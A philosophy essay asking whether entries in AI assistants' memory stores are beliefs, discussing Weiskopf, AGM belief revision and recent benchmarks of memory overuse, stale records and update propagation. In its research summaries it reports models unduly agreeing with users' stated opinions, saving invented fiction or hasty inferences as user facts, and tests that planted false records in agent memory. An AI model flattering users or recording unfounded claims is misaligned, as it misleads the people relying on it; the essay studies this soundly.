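For the first three tasks, the table describes the assistant better than a single answer to whether it believes the user is vegetarian. A plain "yes" doesn't fit the weekend in Lyon, and a plain "no" doesn't fit the first two tasks. "Unsure" doesn't fit either, since an unsure assistant would hedge or ask, and this one does neither. But the table is longer than a single answer, and with enough rows it would become a mere list of things the assistant does. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to account for as much of a person's sensible behaviour as possible but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. Here two rows might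 be enough, one for requests that mention food and one for requests that merely involve it.

We can describe such cases quite well in everyday speech, as when we say of a friend, "She knows I'm vegetarian, but she never thinks of it when she's planning a trip." Elga and Rayo deny that access in any single situation is enough for belief. They would say that someone believes something if their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief. By that standard, an assistant that fails only when planning trips believes the user is vegetarian. A system that can answer the direct question but almost never acts on the answer, like GPT-4o-mini with the whole history, probably doesn't have the belief.

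Elga and Rayo don't say how information gets to where it is needed, so an access table doesn't show whether the information was stored or generated when needed. Like interpretationism, the table can therefore support the claim that the assistant believes something, but not the claim that the record is the belief.

"Fragmented" may also be the wrong word for this assistant. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes Elga and Rayo's picture, in which a person's beliefs are divided among several states, from an approach that concerns how representations are processed. The assistant seems to fit the second better, since it has one sentence in one store, and the rows differ because of how the software searches and how the model reads. ChatGPT comes closer to fragmentation when a saved memory conflicts with an old chat.

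The butcher's wedding doesn't fit the account. An access table predicts behaviour by assuming that people act sensibly on the information they have, and a sensible writer who knew the user was vegetarian would still have the butcher's guests served beef.

### Records used where they do not belong

Pulipaka and colleagues studied errors like the one with the lentil loaf. They wrote 500 test cases, each with a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user and a single request. In 200 cases, the memories were irrelevant to the request, and the model failed if they distorted its reply. In another 200, the memories included the user's opinions or traits but the request called for an objective answer, and the model failed if it deferred to the user. In the last 100, a good answer required the memories.

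The median failure rates across 18 models were 53 percent for irrelevant memories, 97.8 percent for undue agreement and 16.5 percent for failing to use memories that were needed. The first two figures overstate how often models fail in these ways in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a case as failed if even one of three replies went wrong. A model that fails 53 percent of cases could be going wrong in as few as 22 percent of its individual replies (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53). For undue agreement, the same calculation still gives at least 72 percent.

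The memories themselves caused much of the harm. Irrelevant material distorted replies 2 to 12 times less often when the researchers gave each request another user's memories, and undue agreement dropped substantially when they switched memory off.

Such overuse often doesn't count against belief. A friend who mentions your vegetarianism while helping you choose tyres is tactless, but still believes that you're vegetarian. Cases like the butcher's wedding are different. Models in the study often applied the user's traits to other people in a similar position. When a model does this, the record is working as something like a general hint that meatless food is wanted, not as a belief about the user.

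Undue agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the store contains a record that the user thinks sunscreen does more harm than good, and the user asks how to prepare for a week at the beach. If the assistant leaves out sunscreen, it may have taken the user's opinion for a fact, although the record shows only that the user holds that opinion. Or it may be telling the user what they want to hear without believing it. Asking the assistant for a packing list for somebody else would help to separate these explanations, provided that it distinguishes its users from other people.

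Preventing overuse tends to cause underuse. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered out memories whose embeddings were not similar enough to the request. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 60 percent, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50 percent to zero and undue agreement fell from 88 to 14 percent, but failures in cases that needed memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having a second model select the memories caused far fewer failures in cases that needed memory, but it hardly reduced undue agreement. GPT-5.2 overused memory least, with irrelevant memories distorting its replies in only 4 percent of cases, but it failed 23 percent of the cases that needed memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2 percent of the cases that needed memory, but irrelevant memories distorted its replies in 18 percent of cases.

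A standing belief has to affect behaviour when it is relevant and not when it isn't, and people mostly manage this without effort. Users seem to want the same from an assistant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, written with and without their memories. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used the memories, and they liked heavy personalisation less. Automatic judges favoured the personalised answers more often than the people did. This is a reason for some caution about the act test, in which a model gave credit for visible attention to the user's preferences, although human raters largely agreed with the model's verdicts.

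### What notes files change

Researchers can check a coding agent's work by running the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no notes files, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed such files. The agents worked without a file, with a file that an agent had generated using its maker's recommended settings, or, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file.

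The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20 to 23 percent, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19 percent.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounted for the extra cost. Descriptions of the project had much less effect. Most of the generated files included an overview of the code, but agents that had one were no quicker to find the files they needed to change.

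Descriptions are the part of a notes file that could be beliefs. Their small effect is only weak evidence that they aren't, because an agent can see how a project is laid out by listing its folders. The code is in effect a second copy of the description, and removing one of two copies often changes nothing, as with the two records about restaurants. A fairer test would use a fact that the agent couldn't easily discover, such as that the fast test option skips the database. Anthropic similarly advises users to leave out what Claude can see for itself and devote most of the file to the project's pitfalls.

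Other evidence is more favourable to stored notes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which agents from OpenAI's Codex family worked more efficiently with AGENTS.md files, though that study didn't control for how the agents received them. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports a trial of a system in which coding agents save short facts about a project as they work. Developers accepted 90 percent of the agent's proposed changes when it had these records and 83 percent when it didn't. GitHub was testing its own product, and developers' approval is a looser standard than passing tests. Still, short facts that an agent has judged useful for later work plausibly help more than a general overview.

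### Taking a record to be true

Otto trusts his notebook automatically, but some makers tell their agents not to trust their memory that way. In another prompt, LangChain warns the model that its memory "may be outdated, incorrect, or written by someone other than the current user", and tells it to prefer the user's message or evidence from the agent's tools when the memory conflicts with either.

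Each record in GitHub's Copilot cites particular lines of code, and the agent is instructed to check those lines before using the record. The agent should save a corrected version if the code contradicts the record, and can save the record again to renew its date if the code supports it. Records otherwise expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's preview announcement (2026). GitHub tested this process by planting false records that cited irrelevant or non-existent code, and reports that the agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the records in every test case.

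Those agents had instructions to be suspicious and code to check the records against. Without either, models seem to take records largely at face value. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini acted more often on preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user's group than on ones that went against it when it had the whole history. With a memory system, the pattern reversed. The retrieved text apparently influenced the model more than the stereotype did.

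If belief required automatic endorsement, an agent would have beliefs only if it accepted its records without checking them. Michaelian (2012) argues in *Is external memory memory?* that human memory doesn't meet this condition. People monitor what they recall, often without noticing, and reject some of it because it lacks detail or seems to come from an unreliable source. You may have a clear image of locking the front door this morning and still go back to check, because the image could be from yesterday. Michaelian therefore proposes a weaker condition, that a person decides whether to accept what they retrieve and trusts at least some of it. Otto meets this condition too, since he happens to accept everything he retrieves.

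Clark and Chalmers could reply that their condition is about belief, not memory. You don't believe a memory that you reject, so endorsement may be what separates the beliefs in a store from its other contents. Michaelian considers a similar reply but finds it hard to see what the conditions are for, if not memory. Both positions are still compatible with the view that a record can be a belief if the system would accept it on retrieval, even if the system can reject other records.

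But Copilot's checks are more thorough than the monitoring Michaelian describes. A person who senses that a memory is vague is still relying on memory, whereas an agent that opens the cited file and reads the line is relying on the file, and uses the record only to find it. Someone who checks the stove every time they leave the house doesn't quite believe that it's off. Similarly, a Copilot record is perhaps better described as a lead than as a belief. By contrast, an assistant has no file in which to look up the user's diet. It can ask, but if nothing prompts it to, it goes by the record, as Otto does.

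## Revision: whether a change in one record changes the others

When Inga hears that the museum has closed for good, she stops believing that it is on 53rd Street and stops expecting to have lunch in its café, without having to go through her beliefs one by one. The line in Otto's notebook stays the same until somebody crosses it out.

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, argues that this difference disqualifies the notebook's entries as beliefs. Weiskopf accepts that the notebook has all four features that Clark and Chalmers list, but thinks the list leaves out informational integration. People who believe that Sam and Max are married normally also believe that the two share an address, and they stop assuming this if they hear of a divorce. Weiskopf counts this kind of adjustment as part of what makes a state a belief.

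The main example is Waldo, whose memory fails only now and then. Waldo writes "The museum is on 53rd Street" in a notebook, and later learns that a bypass has replaced the museum. Waldo remembers this without writing it down. If Waldo also remembered that the museum café made a good latte, that belief would disappear or change to the past tense, but a notebook line about the latte would stay unchanged.

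Otto is worse off because he keeps everything in the notebook. Page 10 may give the museum's address while page 20 records its demolition, and writing on page 20 does not change page 10. If both lines are Otto's beliefs, he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and also that it no longer exists. Weiskopf concludes that either the lines are not beliefs or Otto is remarkably irrational, and sees little point in calling him irrational. We attribute beliefs largely to predict how people will respond to news, and it is hard to predict whether someone with both of these beliefs would try to visit the museum.

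Weiskopf allowed that beliefs could be stored outside the head. If Waldo checked the whole notebook after each new entry and corrected every line it affected, the notebook could meet the requirement, even if this was slow. The imaginary device that Waldo's friend Wanda uses would be a better candidate, because it connects directly to her brain and adjusts its own contents as she learns things. Weiskopf doubted that anyone had a store like this.

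Some AI memory stores are now closer to Wanda's device than to Otto's notebook. A model reads new material and can change old records because of it. OpenAI's background process even rewrites the record of a trip in the past tense once its date has passed. Researchers can measure how well such stores integrate their contents.

### Conflicts that nobody announces

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to Weiskopf's requirement in *STALE*. They studied what they call implicit conflict, in which a later remark undermines an earlier record without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a user asks for gear for cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that remembers both should not suggest cycling to work this week.

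Their test covers two kinds of conflict, with 200 scenarios of each:

- **Same-attribute conflicts:** the two remarks concern the same fact. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland.
- **Propagated conflicts:** a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

A language model generated the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each of the 400 scenarios, making 1,200 in all:

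- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Resistance:** a request that takes the old state for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The system passes only if it corrects the assumption.
- **Adaptation:** an ordinary request that mentions neither remark, such as a commuting plan for the week.

Here are the results for seven of the systems, in percent. The first four are models that read the history directly, and the last three are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini.

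| Question and kind of conflict | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | mem0 | LightMem | CUPMem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition, same attribute | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Recognition, propagated | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Resistance, same attribute | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Resistance, propagated | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
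| Adaptation, same attribute | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Adaptation, propagated | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 8.3 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the existing systems, at 55.2 percent overall. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, scored higher. Nearly every system did worse on propagated conflicts, which matter most for Weiskopf's objection because resolving them requires revising one belief when a different one changes.

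The resistance scores are very low, but they are a doubtful measure of belief. People also tend to go along with a false assumption in a question. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. A user with a broken leg might also have a sensible reason to want the bike serviced.

Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that the dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so a model that kept the old belief for the time being would not be clearly wrong.

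LightMem's failures are more informative because Chao and colleagues examined its store. When new evidence arrived, the search returned the matching old evidence among its top three results in 60.5 percent of cases. The system classified only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update and left the rest unchanged alongside the new evidence.

Models that read the whole history may reconcile old and new information only when a question makes them do so, if they do so at all. Chao and colleagues found some evidence of this in two Qwen models by measuring attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on one stretch of text while processing another. The models drew on both the old and the new conversation when processing the question, but drew only weakly on the old conversation when processing the new one. The samples were small, and attention is an imperfect guide to what a model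 uses. Still, revising late isn't obviously a failure of belief. Someone who knows that a friend has moved abroad may not realise that the friend's old number is useless until they go to call it.

### When the store changes and the reply does not

CUPMem is designed to update related records when one fact changes, which LightMem mostly failed to do. When a new conversation arrives, a model checks the old records that the conversation might affect, including records about other parts of the user's life, and marks each one as still good, out of date, replaced or unsettled. The model that answers the user's questions then treats only the good records as current. With the same small model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent.

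But the replies often did not match the updated store. For same-attribute conflicts, the system recognised the change 91 percent of the time, but its plans and recommendations reflected it only 32 percent of the time. For propagated conflicts, the figures were 89 and 43 percent. Part of this gap is probably because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted much more often without any memory system.

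The gap is awkward for the claim that the record is the belief, because that claim implies that CUPMem revised its beliefs in about nine cases out of ten and then usually acted as if it hadn't. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between their know and act tests, but the facts in those tests had not changed.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tried to close the gap by checking each reply before the user sees it. The obvious method, listing the claims in a draft and comparing them with memory, works badly for open-ended requests because a draft can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend outings around Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption every time if the question contained it, 88 percent of the time if the question asked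 about it, and 38 percent of the time if the request was open-ended.

Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each change. They say that a draft depends on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of the draft, whether or not the draft mentions it. StateAuditor has to estimate this dependence with a language model, but ordinary code checks that the evidence for the new state is later than the evidence for the old one. If the draft relies on something outdated, a model rewrites the draft.

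Sun and He tested the audit on all 400 scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. The overall score was 39.5 percent with no audit, 68.6 percent with an earlier version, and 73.6 percent with the final one. Adaptation rose from 63.5 percent with no audit to 80.5 percent with the final version for same-attribute conflicts, and from 49 to 75.5 percent for propagated ones.

Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than the models in the table, but its unaudited score cannot be compared directly with Gemini's 55.2 percent because it saw only short extracts from each history. It also showed a different pattern of results, adapting to 49 percent of the propagated changes but recognising only 29 percent when asked about them. Perhaps recognition was lower because a direct question about the old state mostly retrieves passages about that state. Recognising a change and acting on it seem to be partly separate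 abilities, and a system can be better at either one.

The audit also rewrote 80 percent of the replies in examples without any conflict, mostly to add a question checking some fact with the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3 percent and still scored 72.3 percent on the main test. The full audit did not improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

StateAuditor corrects the reply but not the store, so it has to make the correction again in the next reply. Similarly, a person who has moved house may start to turn into their old street several evenings in a row before catching the mistake. We would put this down to habit rather than a belief that they still live there. An assistant with an up-to-date store and an effective audit could be in much the same position. The comparison is less convincing for CUPMem, which has nothing to catch the error and gets most of its plans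 wrong. The new belief would explain little of its behaviour beyond its answers to direct questions.

### What a proper revision requires

To judge whether a system has revised its records well, we need an account of which records should change. The standard formal theory is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys the theory and the computer systems that came before it.

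AGM represents a believer's state as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. If Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X, then K = Cn(K). The theory has three operations:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever follows from it, even if the result is contradictory. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K − p, gives up enough sentences that p no longer follows, while keeping as much as possible.
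- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and keeps the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K * p = (K − not-p) + p

In other words, the believer first gives up whatever rules out the new sentence, and then adds it.

A belief set is infinite because it includes everything that follows from its sentences. "The user is vegetarian" implies "The user is vegetarian or owns a boat", and any other claim could replace the one about the boat. No computer can store such a set sentence by sentence, and people don't have all the consequences of their beliefs in mind either. Later researchers therefore extended the theory to belief bases, which are lists of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. A memory store is a finite belief base.

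Consider a store with four records:

1. The user is vegetarian.
2. Vegetarians do not eat fish.
3. The user does not eat fish.
4. Seafood restaurants do not suit the user.

The user now says, "I eat fish." The system has to contract by "The user does not eat fish" before it can add the new sentence. Deleting record 3 is not enough, because records 1 and 2 together still imply it. The system must also delete one of those two, leaving either records 2 and 4 or records 1 and 4.

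AGM doesn't determine which. The choice depends on how firmly the believer holds each sentence, which the theory calls epistemic entrenchment and takes as given. A system that is surer of what "vegetarian" means than of this user's diet would drop record 1. One that has met many self-described vegetarians who eat fish might drop record 2. If it drops record 1 and then expands, the store contains:

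- Vegetarians do not eat fish.
- Seafood restaurants do not suit the user.
- The user eats fish.

It now follows that the user is not vegetarian, although nobody has written that down.

A plain overwrite finds the record that best matches the new sentence and replaces it. Here that would be record 3. The store would then contain "The user eats fish" along with records 1 and 2, which imply the opposite. These are the six basic requirements that AGM places on revision, and how the overwrite does on each:

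| Requirement | What it demands | Plain overwrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | The result contains the new sentence | Met |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond what the old sentences and the new one imply together | Met |
| Consistency | The result is consistent, provided the new sentence is | Broken, because records 1 and 2 still imply that the user does not eat fish |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the believer gives nothing up | Not tested by this example, but easily broken |
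| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result | Not guaranteed, because a different wording may match a different record |
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it | Broken, as it is by any finite list |

Vacuity fails when software allows only one record under each heading. If the user says "I can't stand mushrooms" and the software files this under "diet", the new record may replace "The user is vegetarian". The two sentences are compatible, so the system would lose a belief for no reason.

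Record 4 shows that a revision can satisfy AGM without meeting Weiskopf's requirement. Suppose a model inferred that record from the fact that the user was vegetarian. Once that reason is gone, the record should go too, or at least be checked. But a person can eat fish and still dislike seafood restaurants, so the record doesn't contradict the new sentence, and a revision that gives up as little as possible will keep it.

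Researchers have begun to apply the formal theory to AI memory. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) mentions Young Bin Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026), which applies AGM-style revision to a memory that keeps its earlier versions. This combination makes sense because a system can then give up a sentence as a current belief and still have a record that it used to hold it. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) enforce something like the consistency requirement on agents by checking each update for conflicts, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, though only during a single task.

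Applying AGM to a whole assistant is harder. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. Contracting by "The user does not eat fish" would require finding every place that implies it, which can already be difficult when deleting a fact from ChatGPT.

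### Records that rest on other records

Programmers could handle cases like record 4 before AGM existed. The truth maintenance systems that Doyle described in 1979 stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its reasons failed. The characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town have the information needed to do the same, since each of their stored conclusions cites the records behind it.

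Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied the idea to records written in ordinary language. Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The record of the Sydney address is now out of date, and the restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions that depended on it may be too. But the address is still the right answer to a question about where the user used to live. PACMI therefore keeps every record and marks it as active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. It also passes changes along the links between records.

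The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases. Each case included a record that supported a second record, a third record in which the user or agent had relied on the second, and three other records that should have stayed the same. PACMI answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions that assumed the outdated fact, on which PACMI scored 97 percent and the alternative scored 71 percent.

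This is weaker evidence of integration than it seems. Wang, Liu and colleagues supplied the links themselves, so PACMI never had to detect that a restaurant suggestion depended on an address. When they stopped changes from passing along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11 in 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old records, so the new fact was usually in the answering model's input anyway, and the model could work out the consequences from it.

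In the clearest result, a system that overwrote old values in its records answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, because those values were gone. People who move house normally remember where they used to live, so a system that overwrites its records does not revise them the way people revise their beliefs.

In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system finds the links between records itself. In the paper's example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent records that a review at three o'clock is feasible and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. The flight conflicts directly with the record that the user is free, but only indirectly with the record that the review is feasible, so a system that corrects only the first record may still book the review.

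StateGraph picks out pairs of records that may be connected. For each pair, it uses a model to assess whether one record would still hold if the other were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If a record later stops being true, StateGraph withdraws the records that strictly depended on it, unless they have other support, and marks as uncertain those that depended on it only weakly. This is stricter than looking for records on the same topic, since two facts about one meeting may have nothing to do with each other. A topic search can also miss dependencies, such as when a meeting depends on a flight that no record about the meeting mentions.

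On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph identified the affected records better than their own rebuilt version of CUPMem. Its lead was 6.9 percentage points when the affected record was one step from the change and 26 points when it was three or more steps away. The test is small, but the result fits the idea that models often have the knowledge needed for integration but don't use it unless prompted. For example, any recent model can say that a person on a plane can't attend a meeting in the office, but if the records are stored as separate sentences, nothing prompts the model to make that connection when the user mentions the flight.

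### Records with probabilities

So far a record has been either in the store or out of it. People can also be more or less sure of something, and a hint that a friend has started eating fish may leave them a little less sure that the friend is vegetarian. Singh's memory system, Nous, represents this by giving each possible value of an attribute a probability. When somebody makes a statement about the attribute, a model estimates how reliable the statement is from its wording, as a number r between 0 and 1. The system then applies Bayes' rule:

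new probability of a value = (old probability × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the values)

The likelihood is r for the value that the statement supports, and the other values share the remaining 1 − r equally. In Singh's tests, the average reliability was 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. Suppose there are three possible diets, with the starting probabilities in the table below, and the user mentions eating fish.

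| Diet | Before | After a confident statement | After a hedged statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetarian | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.0200 → 0.12 | 0.80 × 0.385 = 0.3080 → 0.85 |
| Eats fish but not meat | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 → 0.87 | 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.0345 → 0.10 |
| Eats meat | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0013 → 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.385 = 0.0193 → 0.05 |

The confident statement has a sensible effect, but the hedged one lowers the probability that the user eats fish when it should raise it. With three possible values, a statement with a reliability below one third counts as evidence against its own content. This might be right for a habitual liar, but a user who says "I think I could get into fish" is only unsure.

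Singh found that on questions about ordinary conversations, replacing the Bayesian update with a rule that always keeps the latest value did not reduce accuracy, because people in those conversations seldom made conflicting statements of differing reliability. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which they did. In one group, the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident, and Nous got none right. In the others, which Singh wrote so that people who sounded sure were usually correct, Nous found the current value every time, compared with 67 percent for keeping the latest value and 90 percent for a language model that read all the statements. The results therefore depend on how often people who sound sure are correct. Confident wording is also easy to fake, so Singh proposes limiting trust by source as well.

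*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with records that can stop an agent from finding out they are wrong. An agent that records "API X failed" after a few timeouts may never try that API (a service that other programs can call) again, and so never find out that it was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, keeps several explanations, each with its own confidence score. Supporting evidence of strength s raises a score from c to 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s), up to a limit of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

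In a text-based simulation of household tasks, agents with BeliefMem succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative and 22 percent for agents with no memory. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the store, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory without probabilities. But they describe the scores as confidence estimates, not calibrated probabilities. The rule for contrary evidence is also crude, because a single observation in favour of a competing explanation cuts a conclusion's score to 0.25, whether one earlier observation or twenty supported that conclusion.

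Probabilities make revision more gradual, but they don't by themselves make a change in one belief affect another. Both systems update each attribute separately. If a user mentioned a broken leg, the entry for their health would change, but the probability that they cycle to work would stay the same unless a model also extracted something about cycling from the message.

### No belief, or a badly revised one?

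If an assistant keeps suggesting cycle routes to someone with a broken leg, we could say either that it has no beliefs about the user's commute or that it has one and is bad at revising it. Weiskopf requires only that beliefs typically change in response to information that the believer takes to be relevant, which leaves some room for bad revision. Fanatics, for example, have beliefs that no evidence will change.

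Grace Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020) offers a clearer test for belief. Helton argues that people ought to revise their beliefs in response to good counter-evidence, and that this obligation holds only if they are able to do so. A state that someone is unable to revise in this way is therefore not a belief, though it may be something else, such as a delusion. The person doesn't have to use the ability. A stubborn man who could accept that his team played badly, but won't, still believes that the referee was to blame.

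By this standard, a poor score on STALE does not show that a system has no beliefs, because Chao and colleagues deliberately left out every case in which the user says that something has changed. A system might fail to infer from a user's broken leg that the user has stopped cycling to work, but still respond correctly to "I've stopped cycling to work." Gemini's score of 92 percent for recognizing same-attribute conflicts suggests that it can take account of quite indirect evidence, even if it often doesn't.

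Helton means an ability to revise that believers have with their present psychological mechanisms and skills. An assistant without StateAuditor therefore doesn't have this ability just because an engineer could add it. A system that only adds records, and whose model follows whichever record the search ranks first, may be unable to revise some of them. In LightMem, the old evidence ranked first for 88 percent of the recognition questions.

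The standard also requires different things depending on what we think the belief is. If the belief is the record, the system must be able to change the record, so a coding agent that can read a notes file but not write to it would have no beliefs in that file. If the belief is a disposition that the record supports, the model only needs to be able to set the record aside when it sees that the code has changed. I think the second view is more plausible, because the agent would behave sensibly with or without write permission, and it seems wrong for belief to depend on a file permission.

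Weiskopf's complaint about explanation remains, because we can't predict where Otto will go from the claim that he believes both of his museum entries. But some assistants with conflicting information are fairly predictable. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76 percent of same-attribute changes when the question was direct, but corrected only 4 percent of requests that took the old state for granted. We can describe this pattern in much the same way that Elga and Rayo describe Jack, by saying which information is available for which purpose. The irrational reading then has some of the predictive value that Weiskopf thought it lacked, provided the pattern also holds for kinds of request outside the benchmark.

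## Who wrote the record, and whether that settles whose belief it is

Suppose Sam's partner borrows Sam's phone and, as a joke, tells the assistant, "Remember that I hate olives." The assistant saves "The user dislikes olives" and leaves them off every pizza order for the next six months. The partner is the author of this record even though a model produced the words, just as a person who dictates a letter is its author. The record is about Sam, but neither Sam nor the partner believes it, so if anyone does, it is the assistant.

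Who wrote a record, whom it is about, and who believes it are therefore separate questions, though who wrote it might still affect who believes it. An assistant could treat a sentence someone else put in its store as a claim to weigh, an order to follow, or a temporary premise, none of which is quite the same as believing it.

### Records that the system writes unasked

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, who had requested it under European privacy law. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. Only 84 of these, or 4 percent, followed a message containing a word or phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT wrote the other 96 percent without a recognisable request. A search for such words misses requests phrased differently, but it would have to miss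 a great many for most of the memories to have been requested. OpenAI says this older design relied on strong cues, but an explicit request evidently wasn't the usual one.

The case for calling these records the system's own beliefs is fairly good. Someone who notices that a colleague never orders meat may come to believe that the colleague is vegetarian, although nobody has said so. Many unrequested records form in a similar way, with the system drawing a conclusion from evidence and keeping it. One user in the study wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The user hadn't said this and might have been choosing music for a nephew. The record is therefore a hasty conclusion rather than testimony, and we count hasty conclusions as beliefs when people draw them.

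Most of the entries stayed closer to what users had said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the ratings may be too low, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. The study's headline figure, that 84 percent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users said, measures shared words, so "User hates Nirvana" would score about as well as "User likes Nirvana". The history also included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake could count as well supported.

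A system can also write down something it has no reason to think is true. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer, and ChatGPT saved that the person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand." The person was presumably a character in a story, and ChatGPT had made up the new job. The conversation was in the model's context when it wrote the entry, so it could tell that this was fiction. A model that reads only the entry months later might take the character for a friend of the user. Novelists write sentences they don't believe, and a system can likewise compose a record by itself without believing it. How the system later uses the record is better evidence of belief than who wrote it.

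### Premises that users and developers supply

When a user says "I'm vegetarian, please remember that", the record rests on the user's testimony. That doesn't rule out its being the assistant's belief. People hold many beliefs on someone else's word, including when and where they were born.

But users and developers also store sentences for other reasons. A user who wants franker answers about medicines could save "The user is a doctor". An airline could put "All passengers have read the baggage rules" in its assistant's notes so that the assistant won't recite the rules in every chat. Both sentences have the form of statements and could be false. The airline probably doesn't believe its sentence and may not need the assistant to believe it either.

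The attitude the airline wants is what philosophers call *acceptance*. The distinction between acceptance and belief owes most to L. Jonathan Cohen, whose definitions Alston quotes and adapts in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider the matter. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a given context, whether or not it feels true. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter gives the example of a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts, while trying the case, that he is innocent. She can decide to accept this but not to believe it, and she can drop the premise when she goes to brunch. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim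 in one context and not in another, and that doing so is more than supposing or pretending.

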